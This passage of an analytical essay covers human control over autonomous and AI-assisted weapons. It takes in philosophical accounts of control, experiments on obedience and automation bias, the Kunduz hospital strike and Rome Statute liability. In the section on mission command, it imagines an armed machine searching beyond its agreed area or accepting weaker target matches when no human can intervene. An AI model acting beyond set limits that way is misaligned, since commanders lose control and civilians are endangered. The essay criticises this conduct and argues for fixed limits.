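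The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that, in fog, mistakes every vehicle for a truck. Suppose the software makes no mistakes on 98 missions out of 100, but on the other two, fog makes it mistake every lorry for a launcher. The chance of a false match on any one mission is then 2 per cent, but when it happens all 20 lorries match. The average is still 0.4 false matches per mission, the same as with independent errors. A commander with a single drone would prefer the errors to be concentrated in a few missions, but one who sends twenty drones with the same software could destroy twenty civilian lorries within an hour of fog.

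In Zaporizhzhia, the planners seem to have limited the attack quite narrowly, to one petrol station and a few kinds of target, and the software probably did not mistake anything for a propane tank. The limits did not protect the three people because the planners had aimed at a civilian place and the drone could not reliably fly round a building. Limiting the type of target does not protect people standing next to it or under the flight path.

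### Extending the will or offloading it

Wood would not conclude that the planners lacked control. He calls a weapon "will-extending" if a competent person decides what to do and uses the weapon to do it, knowing roughly what could go wrong. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade even though he can't choose where each fragment goes. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, in Wood's view, but is grossly negligent.

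A "will-offloading" system leads people to defer to it. Wood's chief example is decision-support software, because it gives its recommendation before the human starts thinking. He argues that a person who just goes along with it has become a cog, even if that person makes every final decision to strike. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a human in the loop has more control. The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval was in the loop, yet he may have had less control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon and can't recall it.

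Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets the parameters of a targeting program does the same thing as a commander who sets limits for a drone. He replies that the commander has to think through the whole attack in advance, whereas the analyst comes in only after the software has produced a result. But this compares a careful commander with a careless analyst. A commander in a hurry could accept the manufacturer's default settings, or copy the search area from a targeting program's recommendation, and then launch a weapon that nobody can stop. An analyst could look at the raw intelligence before seeing the score. Whether a system extends or offloads someone's will therefore depends heavily on the procedure for using it. Wood partly accepts this when he says that not all decision-support software is will-offloading and that competence is key.

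The result of his test for Zaporizhzhia depends on what the Russian operators knew. If they knew that the drone often crashed short of its target, they could foresee deaths around the station, and they were recklessly using the weapon as an extension of their will. If they had no idea how it would behave in a city, they were not competent to use it, and it was not under meaningful control. The second possibility is quite plausible because the drone was experimental.

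Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, because he thinks no rule would matter to those that don't. That is reasonable in an argument about whether control is possible. But Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, and someone who deliberately sends a drone to burn a civilian petrol station may have all the control Wood requires. Wood's account explains who is acting through the weapon, but not whether they should be allowed to.

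### A directive signed in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive", which would show what they knew. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. The commander's directive would set out what they want for periods when an autonomous system is out of contact or acts too fast for people to follow. Before signing, the commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speed up that of a slow one, such as an underwater surveillance vehicle.

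Devitt lists nine things that a directive might contain:

- a description of the system, including its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is meant for
- the missions it may carry out, and their parameters
- the law and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who answers for functions the manufacturer designed, and who for behaviour the commander authorised
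- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
- the records it must keep for a later review

Misleading information can undermine a patient's directive, and Devitt argues that a commander who signs after receiving only part of the facts, to suit somebody's agenda, is not acting freely enough to be morally responsible. Advance care directives in medicine have also often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes in ways that nobody planned for. Devitt admits this but answers that people can restrict a machine to a few functions they can plan for. That works better for a torpedo sent against a ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, than for a drone in a city.

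An honest directive for the Zaporizhzhia drone would have listed the petrol station, the propane tanks, the likely presence of civilians and the drone's trouble with buildings. A lawyer might have refused to approve it. If somebody had signed it anyway, investigators would have the name of the person who approved the attack, while they can learn from the code in the wreckage only what the drone was trained to recognise. But an army that wants to hit petrol stations can call them military fuel depots in the directive, and it is unlikely to show the directive to outsiders.

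Hepworth and colleagues, a group of Australian researchers, use the phrase "meaningful human command" for a looser arrangement than Devitt's. They want to extend mission command to machines, with the machine as the subordinate. Their directive would leave the machine room for initiative instead of spelling out permitted actions in advance, as Devitt's does.

They illustrate this with a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay hidden and to report back with a recommendation if a new route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message but has lost contact, so it takes the detour because the purpose is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves when the message arrives.

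The decision seems right for an ambulance, but a weapon showing the same initiative might search beyond the agreed area because the target wasn't inside it, or accept a poorer match because time was running out. Either would remove a limit when nobody could intervene. If the drones in Zaporizhzhia had worked this way, one that couldn't reach the propane tanks might have looked for something else to burn. An armed version of mission command would need limits that the machine may never exceed, whatever it infers about the commander's purpose. The more such limits it has, the closer it comes to Devitt's directive.

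Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch, so responsibility does not disappear. The Zaporizhzhia attack had such a chain, since people trained the software, picked the station and launched the drone. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires at least one person to have understood the whole attack, and a chain of decisions can exist without such a person.

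### A Ranger's case for judgement on the spot

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks that people must make lethal decisions during ground combat itself. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with a decision he got wrong. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire. They hit the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

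Ramos knows that this is an odd story to use in defence of human judgement. Like the Patriot operators near Karbala, he had several reports that agreed and were wrong. He accepts that software might have helped by pointing out contradictions between them. He also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify. He objects to their use in close combat among civilians. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to work out which from behaviour and context. Ramos says that AI "computes; it does not judge" and that more data will not change this.

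The claim that AI can never do this is the weakest part of his case. AI systems have learned to do many things that experts thought they couldn't, and a program could recognise that it should hold fire without understanding a child the way a soldier does. But his case against the drones people are using now doesn't depend on that claim. Training a minicomputer to find propane tanks doesn't teach it to detect people running past them. Even if a better program could recognise the people, someone would have to decide how many deaths destroying the fuel was worth, and that number could be badly out of date by the time the drone arrived.

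A person controlling a drone can reconsider during the attack. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had had a pilot and a working link, the pilot might have seen three people running and turned it away. He might also have carried on, as the crew over Uruzgan did after the screeners reported a child. The value of having a chance to stop depends on who has it and what they are looking for. When jamming cuts the link, the options are a drone controlled by cable, a weapon that acts alone, or no attack. Ramos's argument supports using the cable where it can reach, and calling off the attack in a crowded city street beyond its range.

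### The soldier who launches it

Ramos could say "my decision" because he had heard the reports, weighed them and given the order. Planning an attack in advance might also let a commander feel that the decision was hers. Devitt points out that someone who plants a garden can still feel responsible for it at harvest, six months later. A commander who has spent days in simulation choosing the limits of an attack may recognise it as her own more readily than an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a target he did not choose. Devitt also warns that such commanders could suffer moral injury if the weapon does something they did not intend, which would suggest that they still saw its actions as their own.

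But the person who plans the attack need not be the person who launches the drone. In Zaporizhzhia, one group may have trained the software, another chosen the petrol station, and a third carried the drones to a field and launched them. If the launch crew received drones with the target already loaded, they contributed little besides their labour and would be alienated in Marx's sense. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they felt powerless, but they might have, because nothing they did after the launch could make a difference.

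Artillery crews have long fired at people they never see, using coordinates that somebody else has worked out. The launch crews that may replace drone pilots have lost little compared with gunners, but they no longer have the pilot's view of the target, the skill of flying to it or the chance to turn away. Some pilots may be glad to lose the view, given what the camera shows after a strike.

Hepworth and colleagues mention a study in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans. This suggests that soldiers care about who is in charge, but it doesn't show how they would feel about launching a drone whose target other people had chosen months or hours before, since the crew would neither direct the machine nor take directions from it.

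A small unit could avoid most of this separation by letting the same people choose the area, set the limits and launch the drone. In a larger force, the crew could at least read the directive and have the right to refuse. A practical test would be to ask the soldier at the launch site what the drone will attack, where it may search and when it will stop. A soldier who can answer and could have called off the launch has a share in the attack, while one who knows only which button to press is in much the same position as Horowitz and Scharre's man with the light bulb.

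## Experiments on obeying orders and taking machine advice

Nobody seems to have asked the crews who launch autonomous drones whether the attacks feel like their own. Psychologists have studied related questions in laboratory experiments with students and military cadets, where they can give one person an order and leave another free to choose. Such experiments can show that an order or a piece of advice caused a change, which testimony from Gaza or Ukraine cannot. But the worst real harm in any of them was a painful electric shock, and no participant was at war. The experimenters also studied orders from people and advice from machines separately, although a soldier at a targeting screen may face both at once.

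### Judging a fraction of a second

People give unreliable answers when a researcher asks how much control they felt, because they like to take credit for good results and they know what they ought to say. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) therefore used an indirect measure. A person presses a key, a tone sounds 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the person estimates the delay. In earlier experiments, people judged such delays to be shorter when they had moved on purpose than when a magnetic pulse to the brain had moved them. Psychologists call this shortening intentional binding. Researchers treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

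In the experiment, two volunteers faced each other across a table. One wore electrodes on his left hand. The other, called the "agent", had a key marked SHOCK and a key marked NO SHOCK. He earned a little money by giving shocks, and could see the other man's hand twitch when he did. Sometimes he chose the key himself, and sometimes an experimenter told him which one to press. A tone followed the key press in both cases. Both men had felt the shocks beforehand, and they swapped places halfway through.

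Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, by contrast, used fake shocks to test how far people would go, and 65 per cent went on to levels they believed were dangerous. Hardly anyone disobeyed Caspar and colleagues, so their results concern what obeying feels like rather than who would refuse.

### Cadets, privates and future officers

The first of their two studies compared 39 civilian students in Belgium with 38 cadets who had just started at the country's Royal Military Academy. The civilians judged the delays longer under orders, so by this measure they lost some sense of agency. The cadets' estimates were about the same in both conditions. It made no difference whether the orders came from an army captain in uniform or a scientist in ordinary clothes.

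The second study compared another 28 first-year cadets with 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, and 27 privates, who had served for a similar time. In the table, a lower score means a stronger sense of agency, and the first-year cadets are those from the first study.

| Group | Score when free to choose | Score under orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian students | −0.17 | 0.11 |
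| First-year cadets | −0.03 | Not significantly different |
| Senior cadets | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Privates | −0.01 | Not significantly different |

Senior cadets' results resembled those of civilians. Orders weakened their sense of agency too, so officer training had not made them immune. But they seemed to have a strong sense of agency when nobody was giving orders, which the privates and first-year cadets seemed to lack. Caspar and colleagues suggest that taking orders every day makes free action feel like obedience, and that teaching officers to answer for their decisions can reverse this.

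The researchers call the suggestion tentative because they tested different people at different stages and did not follow anyone through training. The senior cadets' score for free choice was significantly better than the privates' but not significantly better than the first-year cadets'. The senior cadets also had master's degrees, while a private needs only an elementary school certificate. Selection could have produced the same pattern if only cadets with a strong sense of agency lasted five years, but the first-year cadets who stayed had shown less agency than those who left.

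A more serious problem is that the researchers subtracted each person's own average from his estimates to make people comparable. Someone who judges the delays alike in both conditions will then score close to zero in both, whether he felt full agency or none. The scores near zero are therefore good evidence that orders made little difference to privates and first-year cadets, but weak evidence that these men felt little agency when they were free.

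Brain recordings give some independent support to the claim about privates. The electrical response to the tone was weaker in privates than in senior cadets, with or without orders. Caspar and colleagues take this response as a sign of how closely the brain processes the result of an action, but it doesn't measure agency, and it didn't differ between civilians and first-year cadets.

If orders really make little difference to a private, replacing his sergeant with a program may not take much more away from him, at least by this measure, though an officer would have more to lose.

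### Giving the order

Armies assume that responsibility moves up the chain of command. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested whether a commander gains the sense of agency that a subordinate loses by obeying. Women took turns as commander, agent and victim. In the first experiment, which had 35 usable participants, agents judged the delay at 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when the commander told them what to do. Commanders judged it at 477 milliseconds when they gave the order and 475 when they only watched the agent choose, so by this measure ordering a shock gave them no more sense of agency than watching one.

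The commanders still rated their responsibility at about 82 per cent. Agents rated theirs at 89 per cent when they were free to choose and 41 per cent when they were under orders. Caspar and colleagues suspect that the commanders reported what they thought they should feel. But the commanders may have meant it, since a person can judge that she is responsible for something without feeling that she did it.

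It is unclear whether delegation makes people crueller. In one version of Milgram's experiment, obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent when someone else administered the punishment. The women in the first experiment also ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2). In a second experiment, with 31 usable participants, people ordered fewer shocks as commanders (31.3) than they gave as free agents (36.3). The victims in that experiment could not tell who had made the decision, and the researchers speculate that free agents hid behind the commander.

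Of these experiments, this second one comes closest to testing how people take orders from a machine, although the researchers did not design it for that. The commander pressed a key and an instruction appeared on the agent's screen. In one condition, the computer showed a random instruction regardless of which key the commander pressed. Both women knew this, and the agent still had to obey the instruction.

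| Instruction on the agent's screen | Judged delay | Agent's rating of her own responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The commander's, and the agent may ignore it | 372 ms | 83% |
| The commander's, and the agent must follow it | 413 ms | 37% |
| Random, and the agent must follow it | 411 ms | 36% |

The agents seem to have been affected greatly by whether they could ignore the instruction, but not by whether the commander or chance had picked it. This suggests that a binding order from targeting software would weaken a soldier's sense of agency about as much as one from an officer, and that a recommendation she can reject would weaken it less. The inference is tentative because a human commander was still in the room, and only the agent earned money from shocks when she was free to choose. A soldier who can reject a recommendation but loses drones or a superior's goodwill by doing so is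 somewhere between the first row and the other two.

### What the time estimate measures

Some psychologists doubt that judged delays have much to do with agency. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) uses the measure but describes two of its difficulties. People also judge delays to be short when they only watch an action in a virtual environment, so the effect may come from predicting what will happen rather than causing it. The estimates also match what people report about their own control in some experiments but not in others.

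They answer by comparing conditions that differ only in who chose the action. If the agent presses the same keys and hears the same tone with and without an order, prediction alone can't explain a difference. This reasonably defends the comparison, but it doesn't show that the difference is a feeling of authorship, because an order might also change how much attention people pay to the key, the tone or the clock.

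Their own results show that the measures can diverge widely. Twenty-five people lay in a brain scanner and gave shocks to someone in another room, either by choice or on recorded orders that they believed were live. Orders had no average effect on participants' time estimates but lowered their ratings of their own responsibility by almost two-thirds. Among 25 people who did the task outside the scanner, orders changed the time estimates in the expected direction, but by only 16 milliseconds.

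Caspar and colleagues suggest that the orders had less effect because the experimenter was in another room, just as more people disobeyed Milgram's instructions when they came by telephone. That would matter for soldiers who receive their orders through a screen. But if distance had weakened the orders, the ratings of responsibility should also have fallen less. People whose ratings fell more tended to show a larger change in judged delay, with a correlation of 0.38, so the two measures probably have something in common.

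Even if the measure is sound, it captures a feeling that lasts less than a second, whereas alienation in Seeman's sense is a settled attitude. An analyst could feel that every key press was her own and still think her work was pointless.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Advice differs from an order because the person may reject it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how often people reject a robot's advice in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol, said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The instructions included a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

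Participants were not told that the robot agreed or disagreed at random, half the time each. In the first experiment, 135 people reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed 67.3 per cent, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. When the robot disagreed, participants also reversed about two-thirds of their decisions on whether to fire. A human-like body made little difference, because participants still reversed 65.1 per cent of identifications when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

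Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. But it can be sensible to give way to a partner who is better at the job. If a participant is right with probability *p* and believes that the robot is right, independently, with probability *q*, then after a disagreement the chance that the participant was right is

*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

With *p* at 72 per cent and *q* at 85 per cent, a participant has a 31 per cent chance of being right when the robot disagrees, and so should switch. The participants' mistake was to believe that the robot was good at the task. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although it had told them in its introductory script that it could be wrong. They also had little chance to discover their mistake, because the robot disagreed with them on about six trials out of twelve, and one that really was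 right 85 per cent of the time would have disagreed with such a person on about four.

Many of these reversals are doubtful cases of automation bias, because the participants could rely only on a fading memory of a symbol. Those who changed their first answer had been about 49 or 50 per cent confident in it, compared with 66 or 67 per cent for those who kept theirs. Participants were also less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so they did not follow the advice blindly.

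The robot's agreement may be as worrying as its disagreement. When it happened to agree, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may likewise become surer of her own judgement.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest reducing overtrust by making people think for a while before they see a recommendation, or by showing it only on request. But their own participants had committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Making an analyst decide first may therefore do little good if she has nothing to check afterwards.

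Some people will follow advice that makes no sense. Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,500 people to pick a terrorist out of six strangers, given only their number of Facebook friends and how often they posted. Two of the six were average in both respects, and almost nobody chose either of them without a hint. When participants learned that an AI had picked one of these two, 35 per cent agreed. In a laboratory version, 55 people watched a robot make the same choice, and more than 85 per cent agreed with it. After the researchers explained that the choice was senseless, participants replied that the robot must have known something people could not. No group received the same hint from a human, so the experiments can't show whether people trust machines more than they trust each other.

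None of these experiments closely resembles real targeting. Holbrook and colleagues say this about their own task and call for experiments with soldiers, police and medical staff.

### Moral advice from a robot

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 American military cadets, who ran command exercises for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would kill six million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill four million.

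After each cadet had chosen, the assistant sent written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the cadets with a robot assistant, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of those with a human assistant. Nearly half of these future officers changed their answer after one message, which is uncomfortable because the advice is hard to reconcile with the protection that the law of war gives civilians.

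The two percentages are almost identical, but the groups were small. The 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is roughly 26 percentage points either way, so the robot could have been considerably more or less persuasive than the human. According to Tossell and colleagues, a 2023 experiment by Grzyb and others also found that people obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones.

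The assistant next gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time, 28 moved again. Tossell and colleagues describe this as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. The experiment can't establish this, because every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and the second matched the way most cadets had leaned at the start. They may have been returning to their own view, obeying the latest message or guessing what the researchers wanted. It would have helped to give half the cadets the advice in reverse order, and to ask another group three times with no advice.

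The cadets' written comments about the robot are a poor guide to its influence. One called it "a computer program" that "does not know moral correctness", and others said they didn't trust a computer's morals. Few cadets in either group said they were simply following the assistant. Yet as a group, the cadets with a robot moved just as often as those with a human. Software may therefore still influence analysts who tell their commander in a survey that they distrust it.

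### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a task in which they could check the machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, aged 25 or under, who had been to university.

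The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. The rates were 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its main comparison. The lower figures are about half the higher ones, which suggests that the researchers counted different trials, but they do not explain the gap. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 0.6 times as often as the civilians.

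Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to get the answer right. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds in which it was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

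The reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians, are probably far too high. The cadets had 516 easy trials with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258. The paper reports 229 rejections of correct advice, or nearly nine in ten. But cadets had identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in unaided practice, so correct advice would usually have agreed with the answer they had already given. The count seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even if it matched the advice. If cadets did as well in these trials as in practice, about 199 of the 229 answers counted as averse were correct and already matched the advice. The similar percentages therefore don't show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

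The result for automation bias is sturdier, but the groups differed in more than military training:

- The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI was much more familiar.
- The civilians got 52 per cent of the practice aircraft right, which is little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.
- The cadets were all at one American academy, 72 per cent of them were men, and more of them had studied science or engineering.
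- Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation finished the survey, and those who did may have been unusually keen.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, and the difference remained. But a score based on five practice aircraft is a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for it removes only part of the effect of skill. The cadets also answered three years later than the comparison group, and no adjustment can separate the effect of that delay from the effect of being a cadet.

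The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that it was still undergoing tests (4.6 per cent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which is what one would want from an officer. In this experiment, however, the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Officers who trust a system according to its test results depend on the honesty of whoever reports them. In Gaza, that would have meant trusting a figure of 90 per cent that came from one check of a few hundred names.

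### Does training help?

The case for training rests mainly on comparisons involving Belgian officers and West Point cadets, and neither isolates the effect of training. The training also differs, since Belgian officers learn to answer for what their subordinates do, while West Point teaches its cadets about AI and its limits. A cadet could become good at spotting a program's mistakes without feeling more responsible for the result.

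Two inexpensive experiments would be more convincing. West Point could give the aircraft test to first-year and final-year cadets in the same month. It could also teach the course on AI to a randomly chosen half of a class, then test everyone before the other half takes it. If the trained half followed less bad advice but just as much good advice, that would show the course had caused the improvement.

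Training would also have to keep people checking a system that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Hawley made a similar point about Patriot crews. In the aircraft test, the advice was wrong half the time. Had it been right 98 per cent of the time, the cadets' 516 easy trials would have contained only about ten mistakes, and most cadets would never have seen one. The test also covered only ten aircraft in twelve minutes, so it can't show whether someone would still be checking the advice in the sixth month of using a system.

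### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments measured the sense of agency of soldiers who take orders or advice from a machine. The soldiers and cadets in Belgium took orders from people. The American cadets took advice from machines, but the researchers recorded their answers, not whether the decisions felt like their own. The experiments also did not measure alienation in Seeman's sense or follow anyone long enough for it to develop. The surveys of drone crews asked about distress and lasted no longer than the experiments.

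An experiment could combine the two kinds of research. Soldiers would identify targets from pictures they could check, in five conditions:

| Condition | Who or what proposes the answer | May the soldier reject it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free choice | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Human order | An officer | No |
| Machine order | A program | No |
| Human advice | An officer | Yes |
| Machine advice | A program | Yes |

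The officer's and the program's messages would use the same words on the same screen and be right equally often. Each wrong answer would have a real consequence for another volunteer, such as losing money or receiving a mild shock. The researchers would record each soldier's estimate of the delay after each key press and ask how responsible and how powerless the soldier felt. They would also count how often soldiers accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice when it contradicted their first answer. Each soldier would go through the conditions in random order, and the sample would include privates and officers.

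An experiment comparing human orders with machine orders would need more people than most of the earlier experiments. Caspar and colleagues calculated that 22 people were enough to detect the effect of orders seen in their previous work. The difference between a human order and a machine order might be half as large, in which case the experiment would need four times as many people, or nearly 90. Comparing privates with officers would require still more.

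If machine orders weakened the sense of agency more than human orders with the same wording and accuracy, the machine itself would be part of the cause. Otherwise, the worry about soldiers directed by machines would largely be an old worry about obedience. Comparing advice with orders would show how much the right to refuse matters to the person who has it.

Alienation takes longer than an afternoon to develop. Armies rarely give new software to every unit on the same day, so they could choose at random which units get it first. Researchers could survey all the units before the software arrives, six months later and a year later, with questions based on Seeman's five meanings of alienation. During exercises, researchers could also plant false targets among the real ones and see who notices.

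They would also have to check that rejecting a simulated strike stops it, because soldiers might feel in control even if the reject button did nothing.

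## Who is held responsible when a person acts on a machine's output

Early on 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired 211 rounds at a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Doctors Without Borders (2016), also known as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), ran the hospital and counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. The crew's equipment gave them first wrong and then correct information, and they used both poorly. The official inquiry details how people and equipment failed together. Most other evidence on responsibility is legal and philosophical argument, along with a few experiments on whom observers blame.

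### The strike on the Kunduz hospital

The Taliban had seized Kunduz five days earlier. American special forces fought their way back in with Afghan units, who planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that night. The American ground commander agreed to have an AC-130 gunship ready to support them. He could see neither that building nor the hospital about 400 metres from it.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) and General John Campbell's *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015) give this sequence:

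1. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire. Its crew missed their briefing and had no list of protected sites, which would have shown them the hospital.
2. On the way, the aircraft's electronics failed, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters.
3. The crew thought a missile had targeted them and moved about eight miles away, where their sensors were less accurate.
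4. An air controller beside the ground commander passed on the correct coordinates, but the aircraft's system placed them in an empty field. The crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital.
5. Once the gunship was back overhead, the same coordinates pointed to the right building. The crew asked for a description. The controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly fitted the hospital, so they returned to it.
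6. A minute before firing, the crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had the list of protected sites but did not notice the match.

The crew were right to doubt the system when it pointed to a field, but they kept doubting it after it became accurate. Their continued doubt is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, though they had some reason for it.

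The gunship crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw nobody do anything hostile. The controller told them that the Taliban held the compound and that the nine people they could see there were therefore hostile. One crew member remarked that the controller was "being very vague". The crew asked which rule allowed the attack, and the controller said they would be defending partner forces. The crew opened fire at 2:08. MSF staff began calling American and allied commands at 2:19, but the gunship did not stop firing until 2:38.

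### Discipline without charges

The inquiry found that the ground commander had "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by authorising an offensive strike, and that the aircraft commander's decision to fire was unreasonable. Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, blamed the strike mainly on human error. Sixteen people, including a general, were considered for discipline, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. Senior officers removed one commander, issued reprimands, and ordered formal counselling and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges.

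Campbell concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime. U.S. Central Command explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts". Someone can deliberately break the rules on when to fire without intending to hit a hospital.

The senior officers counted the equipment failures as a mitigating factor for the accused. As after the Uruzgan strike, people well above the crew were also disciplined. But Campbell approved only some of the inquiry's general findings and set the others aside as unrelated to the strike's proximate cause. This test favours explanations about events just before the strike over ones about planning, although his recommendations did cover planning and communications.

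### What the operator has to know

The *General Principles of Criminal Law* in the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, determine who can be guilty. The United States, Israel and Russia have not joined the court, and national laws differ, but most of the legal debate starts from this text. Under Article 30, unless another provision sets a different standard, a person is guilty only if they act with intent and knowledge. They must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake about the facts excuses them if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge.

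Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, considers a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and needs its operator's approval to fire. An operator who trusts the identification does not know that the car is civilian, so he does not intend to attack civilians. His trust in the machine helps cause the deaths, but it also means he lacks the knowledge that the crime requires. It makes little difference if the trust was foolish, because Article 30 of the Rome Statute concerns what he knew, not what he should have known.

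Other legal standards are less forgiving. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means going ahead despite knowing that the bad result might happen. A national law could also punish negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Coco's analysis suggests roughly these outcomes:

| The operator | Intent and knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
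| Had no reason to doubt the target | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Should have noticed the mistake but did not | Not guilty | Not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Suspected a mistake and approved anyway | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty |
| Knew the target was civilian | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

One scholar wants courts to treat an operator who suspects a mistake and avoids checking as if he knew about it. Coco notes that the court has not adopted this idea in any judgment, and that such an operator might still not intend to attack civilians.

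Software that is right most of the time raises a harder problem. Suppose an officer approves 100 names from a list that he believes to be 90 per cent accurate. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one name is wrong is

1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997 per cent

The officer is almost certain to approve an attack on someone who is not a militant, yet each man on the list probably is one. Judges at the court have read Article 30 as requiring something close to certainty, but the article does not specify whether that test applies to each strike or to the whole series. Corn (2024), in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability*, holds that a person's decision to launch an attack must be judged under the law by the circumstances of that moment. This favours assessing each strike separately, which would probably clear the officer. The commander who adopted the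 list is the more natural suspect because he made one decision about all 100 men, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he meant to attack civilians.

### Commanders, orders and states

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them investigated. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than actual knowledge, so a commander who never asked how often his targeting software was wrong might seem easy to hold responsible.

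But Coco points out that the article applies only if a subordinate of the commander committed a crime. If the operator trusted the software and therefore lacked intent, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The software cannot count as the subordinate instead, because on the usual reading a subordinate has to be human.

Article 25 covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* calls this indirect perpetration. If a commander knew that a target list was full of rescue workers and passed it to an unsuspecting officer for approval, the commander could be guilty even though the officer was not.

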